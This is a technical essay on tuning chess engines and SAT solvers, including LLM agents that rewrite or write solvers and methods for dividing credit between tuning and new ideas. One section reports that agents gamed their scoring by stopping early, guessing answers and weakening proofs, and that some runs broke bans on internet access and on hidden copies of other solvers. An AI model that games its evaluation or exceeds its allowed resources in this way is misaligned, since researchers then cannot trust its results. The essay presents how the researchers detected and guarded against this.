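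The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the change is worth 0 Elo and that it is worth 2. As games finish, Fishtest calculates how many times as likely the results are under the second hypothesis as under the first, and takes the logarithm of this ratio. The change passes if the logarithm reaches 2.94, a ratio of about 19, and fails if it reaches −2.94. A change worth 0 Elo has about a 5% chance of passing the test.

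Fishtest's calculation uses the five possible scores of a game pair, which saves many games compared with counting wins, draws and losses separately. Fishtest expresses the hypotheses in *normalised Elo*, a unit that adjusts for how much the results vary. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, this makes the expected length of a test independent of the proportion of draws. In the December 2023 test, a difference of −0.59 ordinary Elo equalled −1.21 normalised Elo, so a bound of 2 normalised Elo equalled about 1 ordinary Elo.

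A new version normally has to pass a test at a short time control (10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move) and then at a long one (60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move). Simplifications have a more lenient test, which checks that the change does not make the engine weaker.

### Six tunes of Stockfish

The largest of the runs described here, in July 2018, took 2 million games to tune values for kings and pawns in the old handwritten evaluation. By the end, Fishtest had crashed often and some of the smaller values were still changing. The developer thought he had reached the limit of the system, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180714-0613* (2018). The new set of values passed testing after 44,380 short and 32,783 long games. One of these values had failed a test when he changed it alone, which suggests it depended on the others.

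By contrast, the December 2023 tune of search parameters used only 44,000 games, but each side had 120 seconds plus 1.2 seconds per move. That is 12 times the short time control, so the run took about as much computing time as 528,000 short games. The new values passed two tests in the "very long" category, with 52,806 games on one processor thread and 27,630 on several. In a third test, at the ordinary long time control, they made no clear difference. The three tests together used more than twice as many games as the tuning.

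The table compares these runs with four others. The Elo figures are calculated from the published wins and losses. The figures for passed tests are probably too high, because a sequential test tends to stop when the new version has been lucky.

| Tune | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018, king and pawn values | +2.8, passed | +2.8, passed | |
| February 2021, search | +0.8, passed | +1.7, passed | |
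| December 2023, search | | −0.6 (±1.8) | +2.0, passed |
| November 2025, search | −0.3, failed | +2.6, passed | +4.0, passed |
| February 2026 | −5.6, failed | | +3.4, passed twice |
| May 2026 | −1.5 (±1.5) | | +1.7, passed twice |

The February 2021 tune gained so little that it needed 117,840 short games to pass (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20210208-2042*, 2021). The two rows below December 2023 come from Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025) and *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026), and the last row comes from its *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026). Each figure for the 2026 tunes combines two tests.

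### Why settings depend on the time control

An engine searches more deeply when it has more time. Many of its pruning rules calculate their margins from the search depth, so the same constants produce different margins in fast and slow games. Very fast games contain few deep searches, so tuning only on them gives little evidence about how the constants perform in such searches.

It is hard to guess which way the values should change. The November 2025 tune made futility pruning more aggressive, and its advantage grew with the time control, even though one might expect risky shortcuts to matter less with plenty of time. The new version failed the test in short games but scored about 7 Elo above the old one in very long games on several threads.

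Stockfish's guide recommends short games for a quick approximation or for checking that a tuning run works, and games of at least 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move for values that should still work in longer games. A developer with a fixed amount of computing time can play fewer long games than short ones, so the estimates are noisier.

The 2025 and 2026 tunes show how strongly the developers now favour long games. In 2018 and 2021, new values passed tests in both short and long games. The February 2026 tune entered the engine even though a test had confirmed that it weakened Stockfish in short games. A user who gives the engine only a few seconds per game could therefore find it slightly weaker after such a change.

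SPSA is still Fishtest's tuning method. Stockfish 17.1 brought a new program for managing the test games in 2025, and developers retuned the search that November because a new evaluation network had replaced the old one.

### Failed tunes and large gains

Early experience with SPSA on Fishtest was discouraging. In the forum discussion *Double levers*, Uri Blass wrote that he had seen only failures from it. Another participant reported that the tuning runs were crashing volunteers' computers and that he had more success on his own machine. He also mentioned that Kiiski had recently used SPSA to improve the king and knight position tables. Joerg Oster thought that most tunes could gain only 0 to 3 Elo and that even 500,000 games might be too few for ten parameters. In a separate thread, *How many games do you use in order to tune one parameter*, a programmer mentioned a Fishtest run that used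 200,000 games on 12 parameters and "ended up badly".

Programmers of younger engines report much larger gains. *The Gruelling Road to 2800 ELO*, a developer's blog post, gives rough estimates of the Elo gained from several changes to an engine. Tuning with SPSA in OpenBench, a testing system for chess engines, gained about 30 Elo. This was more than futility pruning (10) or better time management (20), but less than better move ordering (50) or letting the network use different weights depending on the king's position (80).

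The difference probably comes more from the starting values than from the method. A new engine's constants are often guesses or copies from other engines, whereas Stockfish's developers have tuned theirs many times.

Thomas Petzke, the developer of iCE, saw a disadvantage in tuning an engine very precisely. The values then fit the existing code so closely that any small change to the code weakens the engine until someone tunes it again. A good new idea may therefore fail its test because the old values do not suit it. If the idea passes only after retuning, both the idea and the tuning contributed to the gain.

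### CLOP: fitting a curve to all the games

Coulom designed CLOP (Confident Local Optimization) to avoid the difficulty of choosing step sizes for SPSA. CLOP chooses a new configuration for each game against a reference opponent and records whether the engine wins. It then uses quadratic logistic regression to fit a curve to the results of all games so far. With one parameter, this curve can have a single peak.

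A quadratic curve usually fits well only near the peak. CLOP therefore gives little weight to games with configurations that the curve predicts to be clearly worse than average, then refits the curve. It repeats this until the weights settle, then draws the next configuration from the region that still has weight. Its estimate of the best configuration is the weighted average of those it has tried. The user chooses only one setting, which controls how quickly the region shrinks, and Coulom found that a value of 3 worked well on a wide range of problems.

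He compared CLOP with other methods on artificial functions whose best values he knew. CLOP did best on smooth functions but poorly on one with a sudden step. SPSA performed very well on one problem after he tuned its settings by hand, but the same settings did not work on others. In the forum thread on Kiiski's method, he wrote that SPSA with ideal settings performs like CLOP, but that in practice nobody can find those settings.

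CLOP also has difficulty with many parameters, because its quadratic formula includes a term for every pair. The formula has 66 coefficients with ten parameters and 5,151 with a hundred.

CLOP also can't replace the acceptance test. In *CLOP for Noisy Black-Box Parameter Optimization*, Coulom warned that the win rate over all of CLOP's games is too low, because some of those games use bad configurations, and that the win rate near the estimated peak tends to be too high.

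### Bayesian optimisation of AlphaGo

*Bayesian optimisation* is the general approach behind SMAC. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind used Bayesian optimisation to tune AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

They had first tried testing one parameter at a time, with 1,000 games for each value. A game took about 20 minutes, so even with 400 graphics processors, each value took 6.7 hours. Testing five values for each of six parameters would have taken more than eight days.

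Bayesian optimisation needed only 50 games per configuration. It modelled the win rate with a Gaussian process, which predicts similar win rates for similar configurations and is less certain about configurations far from those already tested. At each step, the tuner chose the configuration with the highest expected improvement, played it against a fixed version of AlphaGo and updated the model. At the end, it returned the configuration with the highest predicted win rate. Each task involved 3 to 10 parameters and took up to a few hundred steps.

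The next table shows the gains in self-play. The Elo figures come from the published account, except the one for time allocation, which is calculated from the win rate.

| What the researchers tuned | Win rate against the untuned version | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Search parameters, one version before the match | 63.2% | 94 |
| Search parameters, another version before the match | 64.4% | 103 |
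| Allocation of thinking time | 66.5% | 119 |
| Fast players for generating training games, four versions | | 129 to 300 |

The 66.5% was measured against a version that spent a fixed 30 seconds on every move. The abstract gives the same figure as the result of tuning the latest AlphaGo before the match, without mentioning that it came from the time allocation. The tuned version spent the most time around move 150, close to when its own games were usually decided.

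The best values were often very different from those the team had chosen by hand, and the team could not have found them by changing one parameter at a time, or in some cases even two. The fast players, which spent about 0.25 seconds on each move, also needed very different values from the full program. This is further evidence that the best settings depend on thinking time.

Tuning also influenced AlphaGo's design. Early versions judged positions by combining a neural network's estimate with the results of quick simulated games. As the network improved, the tuner gave its estimate more and more weight, and the team eventually removed the simulated games. DeepMind tuned the successor, AlphaGo Zero, with Bayesian optimisation too, and AlphaZero, which also plays chess, used the same settings, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

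### Why SPSA is still in use

AlphaGo's gains were large enough to detect with few games. With 50 games per configuration, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points, or 49 Elo. The model can combine results from many configurations, but finding an improvement of 2 Elo this way would still take very many games. The computing time of an ordinary Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of observations.

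An SPSA update takes almost no computation and needs only one pair of games, whether the developer is tuning five parameters or a hundred. Thousands of computers can play these games at the same time. SPSA also starts from the current values, which are already good in a strong engine, and does not play games to test distant configurations that are probably much worse.

More parameters still add noise, and the saving does not make a weak effect easier to detect. A developer with a new engine, five important parameters and a single computer might do better with CLOP or Bayesian optimisation. SPSA is easier to run on a large scale when the aim is to make small improvements to many constants at once.

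Spall notes that SPSA is mainly limited to continuous variables. It can adjust the margin of an existing pruning rule, but it is poorly suited to choosing between two rules and cannot create a new one.

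## Searching over solver code instead of parameter values

A configurator can only choose among options that people have built into the target solver. SATenstein offers more options by turning components of 25 solvers into parameters, but people still wrote every component. Language models can write new code, so researchers have begun using them to rewrite parts of SAT solvers, and later whole solvers, keeping the versions that perform best.

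### The same loop in a larger space

The procedure resembles a local search over configurations:

1. The language model reads the current code and earlier results, and proposes a change.
2. A program compiles the new version and runs it on training instances.
3. The program checks the answers and calculates a score, usually PAR-2.
4. If the score is better, the new version becomes the incumbent. The model then sees the results and proposes another change.

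GRIMIP and APEC use a similar loop, but their language models can only set existing parameters. When the model edits code, there is no list of allowed changes, and many edits stop the solver from compiling or make it give wrong answers. Each proposal also takes longer, and in AutoModSAT, one of the systems below, a round usually takes one or two minutes, not counting any long test runs. Code searches therefore try dozens of versions, compared with the thousands of configurations a configurator may try, and depend on the model proposing good changes fairly often.

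### Rewriting selected heuristics: AutoSAT and AutoModSAT

In *AutoSAT*, Sun, Ye and colleagues gave a language model the code of EasySAT, a solver of only a few hundred lines, and let it rewrite the solver's heuristics, the rules for decisions such as when to restart. In one version of the search, the model changed the best solver so far, and the system kept the result if it did well enough, much as ParamILS moves between neighbouring configurations. The rewritten solvers beat MiniSat, including versions with tuned parameters, on 12 of 19 instance sets, and beat Kissat and its tuned versions on four.

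AutoModSAT applies the idea to a stronger solver. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces ModSAT, which keeps seven heuristics in separate functions so that a language model can change one without affecting the others. The language model had 50 attempts for each instance set. SMAC3 also had 50 attempts to tune the parameters of ModSAT, Kissat and CaDiCaL, another leading solver.

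This is a rare direct comparison between rewriting a solver and tuning it. Across 11 instance sets, rewriting ModSAT reduced its PAR-2 by more than 40% on average, to about 30% below the tuned version's. If the original score is 100, these averages correspond to roughly 60 after rewriting and 86 after tuning. AutoModSAT also had a better PAR-2 than tuned Kissat and CaDiCaL on eight of the 11 sets. However, 50 configurations is very few for a solver with as many options as Kissat, so longer tuning might have changed some of these results. The sets were also small, with 20 to 88 instances each.

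On a set of puzzles called Zamkeller, the tuned Kissat was far ahead. The researchers switched on its tuned settings one at a time and found that most of the gain came from two that turned off steps for simplifying the formula. AutoModSAT could not make this change because neither step was among the seven functions it was allowed to edit. A search over code can therefore miss a simple parameter change if the model may edit only part of the solver.

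### Editing whole solvers: SATLUTION and AE-Kissat-MAB

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, removed this restriction. Their system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and could edit any part of their code. In each of 70 rounds, one Claude model planned the changes and another made them. If the new version passed correctness tests, it ran on all 400 instances from the 2024 competition. The test runs took about 90,000 processor hours, worth $9,000 to $13,500 at cloud prices, while the language models cost about $1,900.

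The researchers then tested the resulting solvers on the 2025 competition's instances, which the search had not used. The three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 of them, compared with 334 for that year's winner and 331 for the runner-up. The researchers ran all of these solvers on their own computers, and SATLUTION did not enter the competition.

The search needed more human help than the paper's title suggests. Yu and colleagues found that the agents often struggled when running fully automatically. People stepped in when the agents could not fix wrong answers or memory errors, and in later rounds people chose the general strategy and left the agents to implement it. The researchers did not measure how much each change contributed, because the search had added more than 10,000 lines of closely connected code.

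The 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, came from a related project in which Hang Ding and colleagues combined an evolving population of solvers with a language model that edited an existing codebase. According to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), AE-Kissat-MAB solved 327 of the 400 main-track instances, six more than the runner-up, Kissat-public.

AE-Kissat-MAB's advantage was entirely on satisfiable formulas, where it solved 173 instances to Kissat-public's 163 and had about half its PAR-2 score. On unsatisfiable formulas, CaDiCaL came first with 161, ahead of Kissat-public with 158 and AE-Kissat-MAB with 154 (the last two calculated by subtracting the satisfiable counts from the totals). The competition compared finished solvers, so the results do not show how much of the lead came from the language model's edits.

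### Writing a new solver for each family

Sun and colleagues concluded in the AutoSAT paper that language models could not write a competitive SAT solver from scratch, mainly because they could not handle enough text at once. Newer models can do this kind of work. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) describes an SMT solver for formulas about equality that a coding agent wrote without any human code. The solver was competitive on standard benchmarks.

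Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, used agents to write a separate SAT solver, or *specialist*, for each of 189 instance families. The 31,809 formulas came from a database of more than 20 years of competition problems. The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of each family to training and 20% to testing.
2. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol received the training instances and wrote a solver for that family. It had two hours of working time and could submit up to ten versions.
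3. A server ran each version on both sets with a cutoff of 600 seconds, but showed the agent only the training results.
4. Three agents worked independently on each family, each using a different format for proofs that a formula has no solution. The researchers kept the solver with the best PAR-2 in training.

For each family, they compared this specialist with whichever overall winner of the 2023 to 2026 SAT Competitions did best on the training instances. The table shows the results on test instances. In the second column, both solvers' scores include the time needed to check their answers.

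| Result | Without checking time | With checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the improvement in PAR-2 | 12.0-fold | 5.03-fold |
| Families where the specialist did better | 121 of 189 | 121 of 189 |
| Families with at least a 100-fold improvement | 27% | 14% |

Counting the time spent checking proofs can reverse a result. On one family of problems, a specialized solver went from 917 times better than the baseline to 3.6 times worse, because its proofs were quick to write but very slow to check.

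An agent run cost $37 and took an hour and a half on average. The results in the table used the best of three runs, so each family's result cost about $111. In total, the study spent about $25,000 on language-model tokens and used more than five years of processor time to test solvers.

Whether a specialised solver is worthwhile depends on how often someone will use it. In simulations that counted the time spent writing the solver, some form of specialisation was the best choice for most families once there were more than 2,000 instances to solve. For small workloads, running an existing solver was usually better.

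### Failures and uncertain averages

Some of the improvements are based on very little data. The geometric mean gives every family the same weight, although the smallest has two instances and the largest has 9,842. For one family of integer programming problems with two test instances, the three agents wrote specialists that were 137 times better, 106 times better and 1.5 times worse than the baseline. The results differed because the agents chose different methods, not because of the proof formats, since both test instances had solutions.

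The specialists did more than ten times worse than the baseline on only two families. The worst failure, about 10,000 times worse than the baseline, came from a single test formula whose variables and clauses were in a shuffled order that the agent had not seen in training. Without that formula, the specialist was 14 times better than the baseline.

Solvers can also fail badly even when the factor is smaller. On the "agile" family of 2,597 circuit problems, the baseline solved 499 of 520 test instances, while the three specialists solved 341, 166 and 98.

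Across all the versions that agents submitted, the median ratio of test to training PAR-2 was 1.01, so overtuning was not a general problem. About 6% of versions were more than ten times worse on the test instances than on the training instances, but nearly 5% were more than ten times better.

Green and colleagues also tested specialists in five real systems on new tasks. The table shows each system's speedup factor when the specialist replaced its usual solver, counting only tasks completed with both.

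| System and task | Tasks compared | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan, comparing circuits | 8 of 16 | 3.47 | 2.17 |
| ORFS, comparing circuits | 32 of 32 | 2.81 | 1.21 |
| CBMC, verifying C programs | 13 of 15 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Kani, verifying Rust programs | 3 of 7 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Conda, choosing software packages | 1 of 4 | 1.20 | 0.89 |

These gains are much smaller than those on the benchmark families, and the specialists made both program verifiers slower. Conda also offers a newer tool that does not use a conventional SAT solver, and it was about 19 times faster than the specialist even without checking.

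The difference has several causes. The systems' usual solvers do not spend time writing proofs, and some reuse work from one formula to the next, which the specialized solvers could not do. A faster SAT solver also cannot speed up the rest of the program.

### No baseline tuned to the family

For each family, Green and colleagues used the best of four competition winners as the baseline. An appendix adds AutoSAT, AutoModSAT and one more solver from earlier work with language models. None of these baselines was a conventional solver with parameters tuned for the family, so the study cannot show how much of the 5-fold improvement parameter tuning alone would have achieved.

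Such a baseline would have been affordable. At the cloud prices that Yu and colleagues quote, $37 buys about 250 to 370 processor hours, two to three times what Hutter and colleagues used per task in their main tests of ParamILS. The speedups in those tests varied too much to substitute for the missing baseline.

### What the specialists won in 2026

Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred early specialists into one general-purpose solver and entered it in the 2026 SAT Competition. They report that it "won the SAT track", but they list a different solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, as that year's overall winner. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group that took part, also lists satsuma-iter+kissat as the winner of the main track, with 276 instances solved.

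"SAT" here probably means "satisfiable". In 2025, the organisers published an overall ranking for the main track and separate rankings for satisfiable (SAT) and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) formulas. If so, the combined specialists would have come first on formulas that have solutions, without winning the main track overall. The only evidence for that first place is Green and colleagues' own statement.

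The overall winner combined Kissat with satsuma, a tool that looks for symmetries in a formula. If two variables are interchangeable, for instance, the solver can waste time exploring both versions of the same dead end. Satsuma adds constraints that rule out some of the duplicates. Anders, Brenner and Rattan (2026) showed in *Satsuma* that this speeds up Kissat on competition instances. Anders, Codel and Heule (2026) adapted another way of handling symmetry from integer programming in *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT*. Adding satsuma to Kissat is a structural change that no setting of Kissat's existing parameters could reproduce.

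### Why checkable answers make the search safe

Nobody can carefully read the nearly 500,000 lines of code in the specialists, but users do not need to trust that code. If a solver reports a solution, a short program can insert the values into the formula and check that every clause holds. If it reports that there is no solution, it must supply a proof, which is a long list of small steps that a separate checker can verify. In this study, the last program in the checking process has itself been formally proven correct. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, every solver in the 2026 main track had to provide such evidence for both kinds of answer.

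Green and colleagues also ran every specialist on the other families, and the checkers rejected answers from seven combinations of specialist and family. A bug in one of the checking tools caused six of the rejections. The seventh came from a real error in a specialist for circuit routing, which read the formula in blocks of 64 kilobytes and lost a minus sign if it fell exactly between two blocks, changing "x is false" to "x is true". The error appeared only with an extremely long clause, so ordinary tests could easily have missed it.

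The checks cover only the answers that specialists return. Specialists can still run out of time or give up, and 97% of them test for the expected structure and decline formulas that lack it, so a user still needs a general-purpose solver for those cases.

### How agents exploit the scoring

A search keeps whatever improves the score, including unwanted changes. In an early trial of SATLUTION without fixed rules, the agents tried shortcuts such as stopping early and guessing that a formula had a solution. Other edits weakened the proofs. Of 20 rounds, seven failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Yu and colleagues then wrote rules that banned such shortcuts and tested every new version for correctness before measuring its speed.

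They also hid the PAR-2 score from the agents for the first 33 rounds, because they feared odd optimisations aimed at the competition's scoring formula. The agents at first saw mainly the number of solved instances, and the solvers improved most on unsatisfiable formulas. Adding PAR-2 and more detailed timings to the feedback shifted the improvements towards satisfiable formulas.

A solver could cheat and still pass answer checking by storing the answers to its training instances or secretly running Kissat. Green and colleagues prohibited both. The hidden test instances protected against memorised answers, but the whole database is public, so an agent with internet access could have found those instances.

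After the experiment, the researchers used language models to search all 567 agent records and solvers for internet access and hidden copies of other solvers. They reviewed the suspicious cases themselves, found seven violations, and repeated those runs, finding no further problems. They checked only a sample of the remaining runs by hand, so the audit may have missed some violations.

### Search or ideas?

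New code is a structural change even if a program wrote it, but these systems find their changes by repeated trial, as configurators do. Automatic search can therefore now produce structural changes that used to require human invention.

Green and colleagues found that the specialists combined published methods with low-level improvements, such as faster reading of the input, and contained no new algorithms. About 57% used the standard method of guessing values and learning from conflicts, usually along with something else. About 61% built a solution or proof directly from the structure of the problem. One, for example, recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves that there are more rooks than rows. These percentages are approximate because language models classified the code.

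Whether the agent recognises the original problem seems to matter a great deal. In a separate experiment, the researchers took puzzles about fitting pigeons into holes and translated them into SAT in several ways. The simplest and longest translation was one of the worst for general-purpose solvers, but it led to the best specialised solver. The researchers suggest that the agent could reconstruct the puzzle more easily from a simple translation.

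The agents' instructions, which were the same for every family of formulas, told them to look for the underlying problem and suggested approaches such as graph algorithms and algebra. With this guidance, the agents worked out what a family of formulas represents and which known method solves it, which usually requires an expert.

An agent's first submission took 28 minutes on average and was 1.71 times better than the baseline. By the end of the run, the average improvement was 4.40-fold, so the later work added a further factor of about 2.6. That factor is only a rough guide to how much repeated trial contributed, because some of the gain came from test results and some from having more time to think and write, and the study does not separate the two.

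SATLUTION also relied mostly on existing ideas. Several of its changes use a *multi-armed bandit*, a rule that tries different options during a run and favours those that have worked best so far. Kissat-MAB used one in 2021 to switch between two ways of choosing variables, and two of SATLUTION's five starting solvers came from the Kissat-MAB line. SATLUTION extended the technique to other decisions, such as how much effort to spend on shortening clauses. The solver now adjusts that setting for each instance instead of using a fixed value.

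New rules also bring new parameters. AutoModSAT produced a restart rule that keeps two running averages of the quality of learned clauses, one quick to react and one slow. The solver restarts completely if recent clauses are more than 20% worse than usual, and goes back part of the way if they are only slightly worse. Comparing recent clauses with the long-term average is an established technique, but the 20% threshold and the weights of the two averages came from the language model. Sun and colleagues warn that there is no clear reason for such values, though a configurator could tune them.

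## How to separate the gain from tuning from the gain from new ideas

A new search rule often helps only after someone retunes the program, because the old parameter values suited the old code. New rules also add parameters for a configurator to adjust, such as the 20% threshold in AutoModSAT's restart rule. Part of the improvement then depends on both the rule and the tuning, so the share due to tuning has no definite value until someone decides how to count that part.

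### An example with four versions

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer adds a new search rule to a solver, and a configurator tunes both the old and new code. The table shows the mean runtime of each version.

| | Old settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 100 s | 70 s |
| New code | 60 s | 30 s |

The solver's runtime fell from 100 seconds to 30, a speedup of 3.33 times. Speedups multiply, so it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where halving the runtime counts the same whether the solver was slow or fast. Each step's share of the gain is the logarithm of its speedup divided by the logarithm of the total speedup.

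- If tuning counts first, it takes the old code from 100 seconds to 70. Its share is ln(100/70) / ln(100/30) = 0.357 / 1.204 = 30%.
- If tuning counts last, it takes the new code from 60 seconds to 30. Its share is ln(60/30) / ln(100/30) = 0.693 / 1.204 = 58%.
- The average of the two is 44%.

The new rule gets the rest, which is 70%, 42% or 56%.

Tuning the old code alone would have achieved 30% of the speedup, while returning the final program to the old settings would lose 58% of it. The average of these figures is one way to divide the credit when there is no reason to count either the tuning or the new ideas first.

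The choice of scale matters too. Measured in seconds, tuning saves 30 of the 70 seconds (43%) in either order, and the two improvements don't seem to interact. Elo is already a logarithmic scale, so it needs no conversion.

The hardest number to obtain is the 60 seconds for new code with old settings, because the new rule's parameters have no old values. The developer's first guess could fill the gap, but a good guess may draw on years of experience with similar parameters. Another option is to use values that switch the new rule off. The new code then takes 100 seconds, like the old code, so tuning gets 100% of the credit if it is counted last. Tuning's average share rises from 44% to 65%, although the programs and the final result are the same.

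The 2013 Configurable SAT Solver Challenge provides a real case with all four numbers, the industrial timeouts of Riss3g and its experimental extension Riss3gExt.

| | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Riss3g | 122 | 117 |
| Riss3gExt | 123 | 82 |

Together, the new techniques and the tuning avoided 40 timeouts. Tuning accounts for 5 (13%) if it is counted before the new techniques and 41 (103%) if it is counted after them, for an average of 58%. These shares are calculated from the published timeouts and apply to tuning for separate instance families, not to tuning a single default configuration.

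### The Shapley value

The average over both orders is known as the *Shapley value*. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, applied it to SAT solvers. For n contributors, the share of contributor i is

φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

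where the sum runs over all n! possible orders, C is the set of contributors that come before i in an order, and v(C) is the performance that they achieve together.

The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- The shares add up to the total gain.
- A contributor that never changes the result gets nothing.
- Two contributors that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares.
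- If performance is the sum of two measures, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares under the two measures.

The calculation requires a result for every combination of contributors. Adding faster hardware to the example as a third contributor would mean measuring eight combinations instead of four. A release with ten separate code changes would require 1,024 versions, many of which might not compile, because later changes often build on earlier ones.

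### Ablation analysis

*Ablation analysis* divides the gain from tuning among the individual parameters. Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, start with the default configuration and a tuned one. From the default, they switch each parameter that differs between the two to its tuned value, one at a time, and keep the switch that gives the best performance. They repeat this from the new configuration until they reach the tuned one.

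With 25 differing parameters and 1,000 instances, ablation analysis takes 325,000 solver runs, or about 112 days of processor time at 30 seconds per run. Fawcett and Hoos used F-Race to shorten the analysis. For CPLEX, this reduced the processor time from 32 days to less than five.

The analysis covered five tuning tasks for SPEAR, CPLEX and LPG, a program that plans sequences of actions. The table shows how much of the improvement in PAR-10 on test instances came from the first parameter changed. The shares are calculated from the published results for each step.

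| Solver and instances | Parameters changed | PAR-10 in seconds, default → tuned | Share of first change, in seconds | Share of first change, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR, software verification | 21 | 570 → 1.32 | 99.9% | 95% |
| CPLEX, wildlife corridors | 20 | 472 → 5.41 | 88% | 45% |
| LPG, Depots | 22 | 38.1 → 0.66 | 98% | 79% |
| LPG, Satellite | 35 | 17.9 → 5.78 | 85% | 76% |
| LPG, Zenotravel | 33 | 29.4 → 2.09 | 77% | 48% |

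Fawcett and Hoos conclude that one to four parameters explain more than 95% of the gain in every case. They measure the gain in seconds, which gives more credit to the first change because the solver is slowest then. For CPLEX, the first change reduced PAR-10 from 472 seconds to 63, and the next two reduced it to 21 and then 7.4. Each of these two made the solver almost three times as fast, but together they account for only 12% of the seconds saved, compared with 48% of the gain on a log scale.

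The Zenotravel results show that the order of changes matters even when all of them are to parameters. Changing one pair of parameters from their defaults achieved 86% of the gain, and changing a completely different pair achieved 88%. Changing three of these four, along with one other parameter, achieved 98%. In the second pair, one parameter has no effect unless the other has certain values, so the method, which changes one parameter at a time, changed them 25th and 26th out of 30 when it started from the default.

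The size of the gain also depends on the instances. Tuning LPG for Satellite problems made it about three times as fast on them but raised its PAR-10 on Depots problems from 38 seconds to 2,644. The first two changes on the way to that configuration reduced the Depots PAR-10 to 6.2 seconds, so a partly tuned configuration may make a better general default than a fully tuned one.

Ablation analysis compares two configurations of the same program, so it cannot show what a new piece of code contributed. In its clearest result, for SPEAR, nearly all of the gain came from switching to a different rule for choosing the next variable. A configurator selected that rule but a person wrote it, so the gain could be credited to tuning or to the idea behind the rule.

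### Crediting solvers in the order they appeared

The ordinary Shapley value doesn't account for when each solver was introduced, so old solvers share credit with later ones that solve the same problems. Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, introduced a *temporal* Shapley value, which averages only over orders in which older solvers come before newer ones.

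Suppose solver A solves problems 1 and 2, B solves only problem 1, and C solves only problem 2. Under the ordinary Shapley value, A gets one point and B and C get half a point each. If B and C appeared a year before A, the temporal version gives them one point each and A nothing, because they had already solved both problems.

Kotthoff and colleagues ran 121 solvers from the SAT competitions between 2007 and 2014 on the same computers. On random formulas, the 2014 solver dimetheus ranked first under the ordinary Shapley value but only ninth under the temporal one, because strong early solvers could already solve many of the same instances. Solvers new in 2013 received almost no credit on these formulas. The 2007 solvers received credit for every instance they could solve, even if an older solver outside the data could have solved it too.

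The method credits whole solvers, so the credit for dimetheus covers its search rules, its parameter values and everything else in the program. Entering a tuned solver and its untuned version as separate contestants would not solve this, because the two would split the credit for every instance both can solve. The data that Fréchette and colleagues used include such a pair from 2014, CryptoMiniSat 4.1 and a version labelled "tuned". On application problems, the two versions solved 193 and 194 instances and had Shapley values of 8.1 and 8.0. Isolating the effect of tuning requires treating tuning itself as a contributor, as in the four-version example.

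We could also assign credit in that example according to the order in which the developer made the changes. If the developer wrote the new rule first and tuned afterwards, tuning gets 58% of the credit. In a real project, developers switch between writing rules and tuning for years, so this method requires a record of every step.

### Did the winner just get more tuning?

The same problem arises when researchers compare rival algorithms, and it was a concern long before modern configurators. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, asked how much tuning of a new program is legitimate, and whether researchers should also tune the program they compare it with. The question remains even if every program runs with its defaults, because no developer would choose defaults that do badly on the accepted benchmark problems.

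Hooker also objected that competitions show which program is faster but not why, because the programs differ in many ways at once. He considered comparisons with commercial solvers almost worthless scientifically, since vendors keep some of their features secret. Developers also make many design decisions after a few informal, unpublished trial runs. Outsiders therefore rarely know how much tuning went into a program.

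He recommended controlled experiments on programs that differ in only one rule. His example was a study of rules for choosing the next variable in a SAT solver. One theory was that good rules make the remaining formula more likely to have a solution, and another was that they simplify the formula as much as possible. The results contradicted the first theory's predictions and matched the second's. The researchers used a plain solver that was slower than some published ones, because the usual speed-up techniques would have obscured the effect of the rule.

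The result of such a controlled experiment still depends on the other settings. If they were chosen to suit the old rule, a better new rule may look worse. Hutter and colleagues argue that configurators can make comparisons fairer, and researchers can use one to tune both programs in the same way. Equal tuning time can still favor the solver with fewer parameters, because a solver with many parameters needs longer to reach its best performance, as Clasp did in the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge.

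### Three uses of computing power

Claims that faster computers drove the progress of this software can refer to three different things:

- computing power spent searching for values, such as the solver runs of ParamILS or the games in an SPSA run
- computing power spent testing people's ideas, such as the games that decide whether Stockfish accepts a new pruning rule
- computing power that the finished program uses when someone runs it

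Comparisons usually control only the last of these. Fichte and colleagues describe running modern SAT solvers on 20-year-old machines, which gives them no more computing power than the old solvers had. But the modern solvers' developers may have chosen the restart intervals after thousands of runs on fast machines that the old solvers' developers did not have.

Searching for parameter values and testing new ideas are easy to confuse because they often use the same computers. Stockfish's volunteers run games for both purposes, so the total number of games does not show how much tuning took place. The two also overlap. If programmers submit a hundred variants of a rule and keep whichever passes the test, people and computers are searching together.

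Reported runtimes can also leave out the time spent searching for settings. In *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, Johnson (2001) complained about papers that use different settings for different instances without counting the time spent finding them, which makes an algorithm look faster than it would be on a new problem. Johnson held that the procedure for choosing such settings must be automatic, that the paper must describe it, and that the reported runtime must include it.

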